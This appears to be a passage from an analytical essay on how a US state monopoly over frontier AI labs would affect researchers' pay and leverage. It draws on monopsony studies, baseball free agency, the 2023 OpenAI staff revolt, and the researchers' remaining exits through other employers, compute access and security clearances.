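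The index of employer concentration is the sum of the squares of each employer's percentage share of the workforce, so it is 10,000 for a single employer and 5,000 for two of equal size. Across all 84 mergers, pay did not change detectably. But the quarter of mergers that raised the index most increased it by an average of 2,764 points, and pay fell for some workers. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Competitive labor markets boost wage growth*, nursing and pharmacy staff earned 6.8 percent less over the next four years than they would have without the merger. Skilled staff outside medicine, such as people who administer employee benefits, earned 4.0 percent less. Cafeteria workers and others with little specialized training had no measurable loss, presumably because they could do similar work elsewhere.

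New managers might cut pay after any takeover, whether or not it reduces competition. Prager and Schmitt checked this using mergers between hospitals in different areas, which didn't change local competition, and found no effect on pay. The mergers that did reduce competition seemed to lower pay by less where nurses had strong unions.

A researcher whose skills are useful only with an enormous computing cluster is more like the nursing staff, and an engineer who maintains a laboratory's payroll software is more like the cafeteria worker. But a state takeover of every laboratory would be a far bigger change than these mergers. Combining two equal employers raises the index by 5,000 points, and nurses could still find work in clinics or nursing homes after a merger. So for specialized researchers, 6.8 percent is better treated as a minimum than as a forecast.

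Economists disagree about how the hospitals held down pay. In the textbook account, an employer with monopsony power hires fewer people so that it can pay less. Prager and Schmitt found no fall in employment, though their estimates were noisy, and they suggest that staff may instead have been in a weaker bargaining position. Setzler (2025), in *Labor and Product Market Power, Endogenous Quality*, found that hospital mergers reduced both employment and wages. If mergers hold down pay mainly by weakening the staff's bargaining position, the Nash formula is a better guide to a state laboratory than the markdown formula.

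Other economists compare pay in places with more and fewer employers. In one study that CEPR reviews, advertised pay was 17 percent lower in labor markets at the 75th percentile of concentration than at the 25th. In another, pay was only 3 percent lower at the 95th percentile than at the median, but concentration made about four times as much difference in occupations that people rarely leave. CEPR warns against treating such differences as effects of concentration, since the same economic forces shape both pay and the number of employers.

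American baseball had many employers, but the owners agreed not to compete for each other's players. Before 1976, a new player could sign with any club, but his contract contained a reserve clause that let the club renew it, so from then on he had to play on the club's terms or give up major league baseball (Hill and Spellman, 1983). Owners had introduced the clause in the 1880s. In *The Introduction of the Reserve Clause in Major League Baseball*, Ashcraft and Depken (2007) examined the salaries of 29 leading players from that decade and concluded that the clause lowered average pay and the premium for changing teams.

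Baseball also makes it unusually easy to estimate what a worker adds, because individual performance is public. In 1974 the economist Gerald Scully estimated what players' performance was worth to their clubs and compared it with their pay. He found that the average player earned only about 20 percent of what he was worth to his club, according to *The Impact of Injuries on Player Valuation* (American Economic Association, 2016).

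A 1976 agreement let baseball players with six years in the major leagues become free agents and sign with any club. Hill and Spellman found that free agents in 1977 earned more than players of similar ability and experience still tied to a club. *Are baseball players paid their marginal products?* reports that by 1986 and 1987 experienced players earned roughly what they added to club revenue, while young players earned less. Both groups played for the same clubs in the same seasons, so growing television revenue cannot explain the difference. The right to leave is a better explanation, although the new system also let some players take pay disputes to an arbitrator.

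Average pay rose from about $50,000 in 1975 to nearly $1.4 million in 1997, according to a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. Free agency accounts for only part of the increase, because consumer prices roughly tripled over the same period and the sport's income grew. *The Sports Business as a Labor Market Laboratory* (Kahn, 2000) reviewed research on several sports and found considerable evidence of monopsony.

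Like star baseball players, the most sought-after AI researchers are a small group who add a great deal of value, and their employers know who they are. But a player who left baseball usually had to take a much worse job, while a researcher who leaves frontier AI can earn a good living in finance or ordinary software. Researchers under a single employer would therefore probably keep more than 20 percent of the value they add.

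### Which outside options employers respond to

When a competitor disappears, workers lose job offers and news about openings. Sydnee Caldwell and Nikolaj Harmon used Danish employment records to study how such news affects pay and job changes. They looked at workers whose former colleagues had moved to firms that then began hiring more, since these workers were likely to hear about openings that others at their firm had missed. The workers with these contacts got higher pay and changed jobs more often, but a raise required a smaller improvement in their opportunities than a move did. So employers respond to offers that workers never take up. Caldwell and Harmon also concluded that individual bargaining is more common among highly skilled workers, which suggests that their result applies to AI researchers too.

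Workers often do not know what they could earn elsewhere. Simon Jäger, Christopher Roth, Nina Roussille and Benjamin Schoefer asked German workers what other employers would pay them and compared the answers with objective estimates. The workers tended to assume they would earn about the same as in their present job. Someone who would have gained 10 percent by moving expected to gain only about 1 percent. AI researchers probably know their market better, because competing laboratories approach them. Under a single employer those approaches would stop, and researchers would have to guess what their skills were worth in other industries.

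Being able to live without work seems to affect pay much less. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (2020), by Jäger, Schoefer, Samuel Young and Josef Zweimüller, studies four reforms of unemployment benefits in Austria. Austrians who quit can claim benefits after four weeks, so they lose less income by quitting when benefits are higher. The standard Nash bargaining model predicts that pay should rise by 24 to 48 cents for every extra dollar of benefits. It rose by less than one cent, and the data rule out more than about three cents. Even low-paid workers with a high risk of long unemployment gained almost nothing.

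The outside option principle offers an explanation, which is that an employer can ignore a threat to quit if the worker is unlikely to carry it out. Few people would choose unemployment over their present job, even with somewhat better benefits, but a worker with a competing offer might leave. Employers who set one wage for everybody, without bargaining, would also have little reason to adjust it when benefits change. Under either explanation, a researcher's savings would not make up for the loss of competing offers in pay negotiations.

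Savings could still give researchers a more credible threat to resign over how the state used a model. The Austrian reforms also changed benefits only modestly, which is different from having enough money never to work again.

### A markdown for a single AI employer

Applying the markdown formula to a state laboratory requires estimating how much smaller its research staff would be several years after a permanent 10 percent pay cut, counting people who never joined because of the cut. If the laboratory would have 900 researchers instead of 1,000, ε is about 1 and researchers are paid half of the value they add. If it would have only 600, ε is about 4 and they are paid 80 percent. In *Wage and employment implications of U.S. labor market monopsony*, published by Equitable Growth, Caldwell and Suresh Naidu describe an ε of 4 as a small degree of monopsony power.

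Most estimates of ε come from firms that have competitors. The largest collection is a 2021 meta-analysis by Anna Sokolova and Todd Sorensen, which covers more than 1,000 estimates. CEPR reports that the best-practice estimates based on how quitting responds to pay range from 6.4 to 9.9. At those values, workers would get between 87 and 91 percent of the value they add.

Studies that estimate ε from quits usually double the response to pay that they observe. Lower pay makes more people leave and fewer people join, and Alan Manning's method assumes that the two effects are equally large. Naidu and Dube report that quits are typically 20 to 30 percent lower where pay is 10 percent higher, which gives an ε of 4 to 6 after doubling. Manning's assumption is reasonable when firms mostly recruit from one another, because one firm's recruit is another's departure. A single frontier employer would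 have to recruit from universities and other industries, so analysts would need to estimate joining and leaving separately.

The table applies each estimate to the researcher in the earlier example, who adds $7 million a year more than a replacement would.

| Evidence | ε | Share of added value that workers get | Researcher's pay, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best quit-based estimates, in CEPR | 6.4 to 9.9 | 87 to 91% | 6.1 to 6.4 |
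| Quits in Naidu and Dube, doubled | 4 to 6 | 80 to 86% | 5.6 to 6.0 |
| One Norwegian school, in Falch | 1.0 to 1.9 | 50 to 66% | 3.5 to 4.6 |
| All schools in an area, in Falch | 0.9 | 47% | 3.3 |
| Baseball under the reserve clause | 0.25, inferred from pay | 20% | 1.4 |
| VA nurses over two years, in Staiger and colleagues | 0.1 | 9% | 0.6 |

The last row cannot be right for a long-term employer of researchers. In the example, the best job outside frontier AI is worth 1, so a researcher offered 0.6 would leave. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes ε is the same at every level of pay, but the further an employer cuts pay, the more people have a better option elsewhere. Many estimates of ε imply that firms earn implausibly large profits. Kline argues that allowing ε to vary with pay, and counting the cost of hiring and adjusting staff, could resolve this puzzle.

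The top two rows are too optimistic for a single employer because they describe people who can move to a similar firm. The baseball figure is probably too pessimistic, given what researchers can earn elsewhere. Researchers' pay would therefore be somewhere between somewhat above 20 percent and somewhat below 80 percent of what they add. The 47 percent figure for all the schools in an area is near the middle of that range, but it comes from teachers in northern Norway, whose work is very different from frontier research.

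The power the state gains by removing competitors depends on how much the laboratories already have. If they now face an ε of 5 and a single employer would face 0.9, pay would fall from 83 to 47 percent of the value researchers add, a cut of more than two fifths. The cut would be smaller if the laboratories already hold pay down. Caldwell and Naidu note that highly paid software engineers often work for employers with considerable market power, some of which have agreed not to poach each other's staff. Competition can be weak even in a market with many employers. In experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace with thousands of workers and employers, offering 10 percent more for extra tasks persuaded only about 1 percent more people to accept.

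Nobody knows precisely how much an individual AI researcher adds, either. Baseball has public statistics on each player, but a successful AI model depends on the work of many people and a lot of computing power.

All these studies measure pay, employment or movement between jobs, not how much influence workers have over how their employer uses what they make. Some hospital research comes closer because it looks beyond pay. Prager and Schmitt mention a 2005 study by Janet Currie and colleagues, which found that hospital takeovers left nurses' wages unchanged but made them work harder. Setzler found that care got worse and more patients died after mergers. Neither result shows whether nurses objected, or whether managers would have listened if another hospital had been hiring.

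A markdown gives only an upper limit on what an employer would concede to keep someone. For a researcher who adds 7 and earns 3.3, that limit is the difference, 3.7. Studies of nurses, teachers or ballplayers can't be used to determine whether employers would concede that much when the dispute is about a weapon or a surveillance system.

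## Listing the employers and other exits that would remain

AI researchers have already threatened to leave over something other than pay, and largely won. On Friday, November 17, 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the three holdout directors reinstated him and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

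### The offer from Microsoft

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and its cloud computing supplier. GeekWire, a technology news site, reconstructed Microsoft's response from court records. By Saturday evening the company's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary. Microsoft estimated that it would cost about $25 billion to hire OpenAI's staff, match their pay and replace their unvested shares, which employees receive only if they stay for a set time. On Sunday night its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

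The employees knew about Microsoft's offer when they signed their letter. They wrote that the company had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees" (Jones, 2023, *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*). Salesforce, a business software company, offered to match the full pay of any researcher who resigned, and extended the offer to employees whose US visas were at risk.

Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Two of the three directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board, and the third, Adam D'Angelo, stayed. Altman did not get his board seat back until the following year.

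Microsoft's offer made the threat credible because employees would have lost little by leaving. They would have kept their pay, colleagues and chief executive. They would also have had the use of Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft already held a license to OpenAI's technology. The offer was open to everyone, so nobody had to choose between leaving and staying with the team.

Staying, meanwhile, had become less attractive. OpenAI had been about to arrange a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at more than $80 billion, and SemiAnalysis expected the crisis to wreck it. Its article *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* put key employees' holdings at $10 million or more each, so some signatories were probably protecting their own money as well as supporting Altman. The board had almost no fallback, since no company can replace 97 percent of its people in a week.

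Toner, who had voted to fire Altman, testified in 2026 that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats that they would leave en masse", as Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Employees also had other places to go. According to Courthouse News, Nadella wanted to stop Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from founding a new company or joining Google or Elon Musk's xAI. Nobody knows how many of the 747 would have left, because the board gave in first.

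Microsoft gained influence as well. GeekWire describes text messages in which Nadella and his colleagues vetoed candidates for OpenAI's new board. An employer that provides an outside option may want something in return, which may not be what the staff want.

The staff of a single state laboratory could write the same letter, and the state could not replace 97 percent of them in a week either. But no company could promise all of them the same work they do now. They would have to threaten to leave for different jobs, and each would have reason to doubt that the others would go.

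### Anthropic and the market for researchers

The OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic in January 2021 had no offer waiting from a company like Microsoft. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, writes that they left over disagreements about safety and that the decision looked economically irrational at the time. By September 2026 Anthropic had 5,300 employees.

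Their departure also created an employer for later dissenters. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling AI more capable than people, joined Anthropic in May 2024. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, followed in August. Six months later he moved to Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, was founding. A state monopoly would remove today's competitors and prevent researchers from creating new ones.

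Laboratories have since bid much higher for the most sought-after people. In July 2025 Meta was reportedly offering top researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Altman and Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, both confirmed that Meta was making offers. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay. In *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 宁明亮Seerning (2026) recounts the dispute and explains that a laboratory bids according to what it would lose if a competitor hired the person.

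A single employer would have no domestic competitor, so much of that premium would disappear. But researchers are also valuable because mistakes are expensive. The same essay estimates that a failed training run on tens of thousands of chips can waste tens of millions of yuan (several million dollars). A government that owned the chips would still have reason to pay well for someone who could prevent such failures.

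Researchers change employers often. In June 2026 Google lost two of its best-known scientists within a week, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*. Noam Shazeer, a leader of its Gemini models, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who had won a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. On July 27 Lilian Weng announced that she was leaving Thinking Machines, and two days later she was reported to have joined OpenAI to lead research on AI that improves itself. By then Thinking Machines had lost four of its founders in a year, according to *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元.

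Over one year, Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, according to figures that 宁明亮Seerning quotes from the data firm People in AI. Anthropic's researchers had a median tenure of only 0.8 years, but this doesn't show that they leave quickly, because the company's research staff had grown by about 150 percent. At least three in five researchers were therefore new, and the median would have been under a year even if nobody had left.

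Being able to leave may also embolden people who stay. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, October 2026) reported that elite researchers were leading a revolt within their own companies. A researcher who makes trouble at one frontier company can still expect the others to try to recruit them.

### Who would still be hiring

If the US government took over all frontier AI work in the country, clearance rules, secrecy agreements or travel bans might legally block some exits. Even if none were blocked, a researcher who left would have to give up some combination of pay, computing power, colleagues and frontier work.

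**Laboratories in allied countries** would probably offer the jobs closest to the one an American researcher had left. Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which the AI pioneer Yann LeCun co-founded in Paris in December 2025, has raised about $1 billion. A researcher who moved there could expect skilled colleagues and a serious research budget, though one much smaller than those of the largest American companies. Pay would usually be lower too. In Israel, competition for AI researchers has pushed the highest salaries to 90,000 shekels a month plus stock options, according to Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026). Those salaries are far below the best American offers.

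Researchers who left would also have fewer potential colleagues. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* examined more than 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025, and found that 41 percent worked in China, 34 percent in the United States, and the remaining quarter elsewhere. South Korea and Singapore were gaining ground, while Europe was slipping on most measures. Conference papers are an imperfect guide to frontier work, because companies keep much of their best research secret.

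A laboratory in an allied country might not be independent of the American government. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so a takeover of its parent could include the British laboratory. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies form a partnership to train frontier models at secure sites, which would eventually absorb other projects. If allied governments agreed to that, a researcher who left the American laboratory for a British one might still work under the same partnership.

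**Chinese laboratories.** A researcher who went to China could keep working near the frontier. Jhallard estimated early in 2026 that American laboratories were about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. About a dozen Chinese companies can still afford heavy pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). They compete hard for staff. Nearly 70 specialists left the model-building team of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, within a year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent.

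Reports of top pay in China differ. ChinaTechNews puts the top annual packages at 20 million yuan, or about $2.8 million. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* reports packages of more than 100 million yuan for a handful of people at each company, and 2 to 3 million yuan for ordinary model researchers. Many such figures come from recruiters, who benefit when pay looks high. Even so, a senior person could probably live very well on a Chinese offer.

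For most American citizens, the larger obstacles to taking a job in China would be language, family, and reluctance to help a strategic rival. Someone who would never accept a Chinese job cannot credibly threaten to take one. The Carnegie Endowment counted 30 researchers of Chinese origin working in the United States for every researcher of American origin working in China. For a Chinese citizen, taking a job in China may mean going home. The share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025.

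**Universities.** A professor can usually choose what to study and publish the results, which a state laboratory might not allow, and would have students and colleagues to work with. Pay would be much lower, and there would be much less computing power. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no academic or open-source group could raise the money for frontier training. Someone who studies the mathematics of learning or the inner workings of small models could continue with little change, but a specialist in training the largest models would have to find a new subject.

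Some people have left for independent research even while rival laboratories were hiring. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that Joe Benton and Josh Engels went into independent AI safety research after raising concerns about increasingly capable systems. People like them would lose less in a state takeover because they have already decided they do not need a frontier employer. But independent researchers depend on other people's models, and a government project might not let outsiders examine its models.

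**Firms that use smaller or open-weight models**, such as banks, hospitals and software companies, would still need people to adapt them. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. A researcher who left for one of these firms would keep good pay and practical engineering work but give up building the most capable systems. In November 2026 the AI start-up Serval was trying to fill 100 engineering jobs and offered each recruit a $30,000 signing bonus and a $10,000 vacation, according to Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026). A tenth of the disputed Meta figure would still be more than 300 times Serval's bonus. A frontier researcher could ask for more than an ordinary engineer, but if a takeover drove out hundreds of them at once, competition among them would lower their pay.

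Chinese researchers already use this exit. ChinaTechNews describes experienced staff leaving large internet companies to start specialized businesses or bring AI into traditional industries, as fewer companies build their own general models. The exit would appeal more to people who enjoy making AI useful than to those who want to find out how capable it can become.

**A new company.** Founders can choose their colleagues and decide which uses to refuse, as Anthropic's did. In 2025 investors put $2 billion into Thinking Machines, valuing it at $12 billion within months of its founding. They were paying for the chance that its founders would build something to compete with the largest laboratories. After a state takeover, investors would have to ask whether a new company could get enough chips, and whether the government would take it over too if it succeeded.

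### How control of computing power could close the market

Frontier research outside the state project could end even if no law forbade it, because private companies might be unable to get chips. Suppose a researcher quits the state laboratory, registers a company and hires 20 former colleagues, all legally. The company tries to rent 50,000 advanced chips from a cloud provider for three months, but the provider has already committed its large clusters to the government, and the chipmaker has promised the government its next deliveries. The founder cannot persuade investors without chips, and the 20 colleagues will not stay long without investment.

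The government may already have the power to do this. The Defense Production Act, which officials threatened to use against Anthropic, lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities that national defense requires. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the government could use the act to monopolize computing power and so ban outside frontier training in practice, without nationalizing the companies. Lawyers dispute whether the courts would accept such a broad reading, especially without new legislation from Congress.

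Chips are unusually easy to control. Belfield points out that many steps in making them are each done by only one to three companies, whereas each item on the international control list for nuclear technology has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Large data centers are also hard to hide. In 2024 Belfield estimated that the biggest training run possible by 2030 would need 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. Audits of the largest data centers could detect unauthorized training.

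Jhallard notes that chip deliveries take months or years, but that a government could turn existing data centers over to another laboratory within weeks. It could also favor that laboratory when allocating electricity or construction permits. Researchers at the losing company would keep their jobs for a while but would have little computing power for their experiments.

The state's control could also extend to employers abroad. Belfield proposes that only countries with an approved system of AI regulation should be able to import the most advanced chips. If the United States also required those countries to cooperate with its own project, a laboratory in Paris or Seoul could hire American researchers only for work that Washington was willing to supply with chips. Chinese companies already face American chip restrictions, so Washington has less leverage over them.

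Losing access to computing power would hurt some researchers more than others. According to 智能涌现, Chinese companies pay for what researchers call "recipes", the knowledge of how large to make a model, which data to use and which methods fail. One recruiter told the outlet that only about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining. Their knowledge is very valuable to an employer with tens of thousands of chips, but a university with a few hundred cannot use most of it. The researchers whom competing laboratories now pay the most could therefore see their outside options worsen the most.

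Better algorithms would loosen this control. Belfield acknowledges that the argument weakens if researchers find ways to train strong models with far fewer chips, or to spread training over many small sites. Algorithms have improved a great deal since 2024, so a small private laboratory might match the frontier of a year or two earlier. But the state project could apply the same improvements to its much larger clusters and stay ahead. Private groups would catch up only if extra computing power stopped making much difference.

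The government would also have to decide how much computing power to leave in private hands. If it took only the few largest clusters, many companies could keep working just below the frontier, and a researcher who left would have several good employers to choose from. If it took every cluster above a thousand chips, a researcher who left would find only small-scale work.

### What wealth can and cannot buy

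Many senior researchers do not need another job. Jhallard writes that a surprising share of the core researchers at frontier laboratories are already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI founder, testified in 2026 that his stake in the company was worth about $7 billion, according to The American Bazaar. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so its employees can sell their shares more easily once any restrictions on selling expire. Employees of a private company can sell only when an investor offers to buy.

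Wealth strengthens a threat to resign over how the state uses a model. A researcher with a mortgage might give up to $500,000 a year to avoid working on a weapon, while an equally troubled colleague with $100 million might give up to $5 million a year. If quitting the single employer cost $3 million a year, as in the earlier example, only the wealthier researcher would leave.

But a rich researcher who is still working has usually stayed for reasons other than salary. Jhallard lists mission, prestige and interesting problems. Quitting a sole employer would mean giving these up, and savings could not replace them. Wealth makes people more willing to make sacrifices for interesting work as well as for a clear conscience, so it does not by itself determine whether they will quit.

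Researchers who left with very large fortunes could fund a small research group or years of independent study, but not frontier work. They could not buy chips that the government had reserved. Cost would also be a barrier, since Belfield expected the largest training efforts to need hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030.

A researcher who lives on savings also loses their colleagues, unless others leave too. In most large projects nobody understands the whole system, and someone who has worked alone for two years may struggle to return. A rich researcher's resignation is therefore most threatening at first, and becomes less so as their knowledge gets older.

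### Shares that employees have not yet earned

Unlike savings, unvested shares are lost when an employee quits, so they discourage people from leaving, and a competing employer may have to replace the lost shares. The $25 billion that Microsoft was prepared to spend in 2023 comes to about $32 million for each of OpenAI's 770 employees, though their holdings were very unequal. Siegler quotes a report that including Sutskever's shares would have brought the total to $29 billion.

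It is unclear what would happen to such shares under nationalization. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, but an unvested share is a promise that depends on the employee staying. Courts might not protect it as they would a share that someone already owns.

Suppose that $1 million of the $4 million a year that the state laboratory pays in the example comes from old company shares that are still vesting. If the government cancelled the shares without compensation, the researcher would earn $3 million and lose only $2 million by leaving. The researcher would be more willing to resign, and the laboratory would lose more from a resignation because it would be paying less for the same work. Cancelling the shares would therefore save money but strengthen the threat to leave.

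The government could instead replace the shares with cash, paid on the same dates to people who stayed. Anyone who left early would still give up the remaining payments, but a group of researchers might resign together after the last one. The government could also release all the shares at once, but this would give people the means to quit and remove a reason to stay.

If the companies remained private under state direction, employees might keep their shares but see them lose value. Jhallard expects investors to value every AI company lower once a takeover seems possible, and people who joined for the money to start looking for other jobs. Confiscation without compensation, which Ackerman favors, would reduce employees' savings as well as their future rewards, so they would have less reason to stay, but some could no longer afford to leave.

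### How the exits would rank for three people

The exits would differ greatly for a rich senior scientist, a recent graduate and someone whose right to live in the country depends on a job. The ranking below is a judgment. It assumes that the government controls the largest computing clusters, that no law blocks any of the exits, and that all three people want to stay close to frontier research if they can afford to.

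The visa holder in the table is a Chinese citizen because 57 percent of the researchers in the Carnegie Endowment's study earned their first degree in China. For an Indian or French citizen, a Chinese laboratory would rank much lower. The government could also speed up or delay visas to steer researchers toward the employers it prefers, as jhallard warns, which makes every exit inside the United States less certain for the visa holder.

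| Exit | Wealthy senior citizen | Junior citizen | Visa holder from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied laboratory | 1: closest to the old work; lower pay hardly matters | 2: good work, but must win a job and move abroad | 2: good work, but needs a new visa |
| Chinese laboratory | 6: near the frontier, but unacceptable to many | 5: few contacts and a language barrier | 1: near the frontier, well paid and needs no visa |
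| University | 3: freedom and colleagues, with few chips | 3: a research career on much lower pay | 4: possible if the university sponsors a visa |
| Firm using smaller or open-weight models | 5: adds money to someone who has enough | 1: many openings and good pay | 3: good pay if the firm sponsors a visa |
| New company | 2: can find investors or pay for it alone, but not at the frontier | 4: hard to finance without a reputation | 5: hard to finance, and the visa may not allow it |
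| Living on savings | 4: affordable, but ends frontier work | 6: lasts a few months | 6: may lose the right to stay in the country |

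## Checking what security clearances and nationality rules do to someone who leaves

The ranking of exits assumed that the law blocked none of them. But a state laboratory would do much of its work in secret, and security clearances and nationality rules would determine who could see it. A security clearance is an official decision that a person may see classified information. Nationality rules limit what information foreigners may see, even when it is not classified. Neither forbids a researcher to resign, but both affect where they can go afterwards, and both let the state shut out someone who wants to stay.

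### How a US clearance works

People in the United States can't apply for a security clearance on their own; an employer has to start the process. A private employer first needs government approval to handle classified material. *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*, a guide on a recruitment site, explains that a company can't request this approval for itself. A government contracting office or an already approved contractor has to sponsor the company.

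The company then decides which jobs require classified information and puts forward the people in those jobs for clearance. It can also put forward someone it has not yet hired, but only after that person has accepted a written offer, according to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *FAQs*. Investigators check police and credit records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also look further into the person's background and check any spouse or partner. Government officials, not the company, decide whether to grant or revoke a clearance.

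RAND's *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* notes that applicants for a security clearance must be US citizens. In rare cases the government gives a foreigner a limited authorization instead.

A clearance lets its holder see classified information only if they need it for their job, a condition known as need-to-know. A researcher could have a Top Secret clearance, spend two years training a model and never learn what the military did with it. This weakens voice as well as exit, because people can't object to a use they don't know about.

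People lose access to classified information when they leave the job that required it. DCSA describes the requirement for a clearance as belonging to the job, not the individual. Someone who moves straight to another cleared job can usually keep the clearance, since federal agencies are supposed to accept each other's decisions, but can't use it at a university or start-up with no classified work. Coming back may be fairly easy, but *Security Clearance FAQ*, an undated guide for job seekers, warns that a break of more than 60 days can mean a new application for the most restricted programs. Former holders also still have secrecy duties, which can last for life.

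### What a clearance adds to pay

A clearance is useful only to state-approved employers, because only they have classified work. It can matter a good deal to them, since a contractor with an urgent job would rather hire someone who already has a clearance than wait for an investigation. Official figures put the average wait for a new Top Secret clearance at around eight months in early 2025, and DCSA has standing advice for companies whose employee's investigation has been open for more than a year. An interim clearance can shorten the wait. *Security Clearance FAQ* says that one at the Secret level can come through within days, and one at the Top Secret level a month or two later.

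The effect of a clearance on pay is hard to measure. In recruiters' salary surveys, people with higher clearances generally earn more, but they also tend to have more experience, and many work around Washington, where pay is high anyway. A convincing estimate would require comparing the same people's pay before and after they received their clearances.

In the earlier example, again in millions of dollars a year, the single employer pays the researcher 4 and the best other job is worth 1. Suppose defense contractors outside frontier AI would pay 1.5 for the same person with a clearance. With that outside option, pay at the state laboratory rises to 4.25 under the Nash formula. But the government is the contractors' customer too, so a researcher who wants nothing more to do with its secret work has to give up their jobs as well and take the one worth 1. The clearance therefore helps the researcher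 negotiate a higher salary, but it also raises the cost of leaving on principle from 3 to 3.25.

Slow investigations give cleared staff another advantage, since the laboratory can't replace them quickly. Suppose a replacement would be worth 3 a year to the laboratory but has to wait eight months for a clearance. The laboratory would then get only 1 from the position in the first year. If the two sides bargained over that year alone, and the researcher's outside option was 1, pay would be 5 instead of 4. This advantage will shrink as AI systems take over more of the work, because they don't need background checks.

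### Losing a clearance

A researcher fired by the laboratory can still take the contractor's job worth 1.5, but losing the clearance rules that job out. The officials who revoke clearances also don't run the laboratory, so they have much less reason than its director to put up with complaints from a scientist the director badly needs.

A contractor's employee who loses a clearance can ask for a hearing before a Pentagon administrative judge, cross-examine witnesses, and appeal to a board whose decision is final. The person can reapply after a year, but only through an employer that needs them to have access, and must show that the original problem has gone away or become less serious.

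Courts offer little further help, mainly because of a case involving Thomas Egan, a laborer. In 1981 he started work at a Navy base in Washington State that repaired nuclear-armed submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because he had been convicted of assault and illegal gun possession, had left older convictions off his application, and had a past drinking problem. Every job at the base required a clearance, so he lost his job. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, and an official there found that the Navy had not justified its decision.

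The dispute reached the Supreme Court as *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The justices held, five to three, that the board could check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one and followed the proper procedure, and whether the Navy could have moved Egan to a job that needed none. The board had no authority to decide whether the denial was justified.

Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance". Officials may grant one only when doing so is clearly consistent with national security, so he concluded that they should err on the side of denial. He added that they may deny a clearance for reasons unrelated to the person's conduct, such as having close relatives in a hostile country. An AI researcher who came from China and became a US citizen could therefore lose access because of where their parents live.

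A Justice Department brief describes a later case in which a court of appeals held that courts also "cannot review the merits" of a revocation. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a report for the Law Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) objects that officials often cite *Egan* to claim sweeping presidential powers, although the case began as a narrow question about what Congress had meant in an employment law. *Egan* also left unclear whether courts can review claims that a revocation violated the Constitution, for example through discrimination, which FAS's *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* described as a recurring source of confusion.

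When Anthropic challenged its blacklisting, a federal judge found that the Pentagon had punished the company for its criticism. A researcher inside the government who lost a clearance after making the same criticism might never get a court to examine whether the stated security reason was true. Federal law forbids agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation for protected whistleblowing, but those complaints go mainly to inspectors general, who are also inside the government. Disagreeing with a lawful use of a model would usually not count as whistleblowing.

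### Robert Oppenheimer

The physicist Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos during the war and afterwards advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over nuclear weapons. In 1949 he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the commission against a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the bomb anyway, and the United States tested one in 1952.

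In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. The charges cited his Communist friends and relatives, most of whom officials had known about for years, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, gave him the chance to resign quietly, but Oppenheimer asked for a hearing.

By then Oppenheimer was only a consultant, the commission seldom used him, and his contract was about to expire. The physicist Isidor Rabi told the hearing that "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period". A three-member board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance, and the majority gave his conduct over the hydrogen bomb as one of its reasons. The commission agreed 4–1 on June 29, 1954, the day before his contract ran out, but based its decision on his character and associations rather than his conduct over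 the hydrogen bomb.

After losing his security clearance, Oppenheimer continued to run the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton until 1966, so he lost no salary that mattered to him. But he lost his influence over nuclear policy because he could no longer read the documents or attend the meetings where officials made it. A wealthy AI researcher with a university post waiting could likewise keep a secure income but lose this kind of access, which may matter more to people who want to change how the state uses AI.

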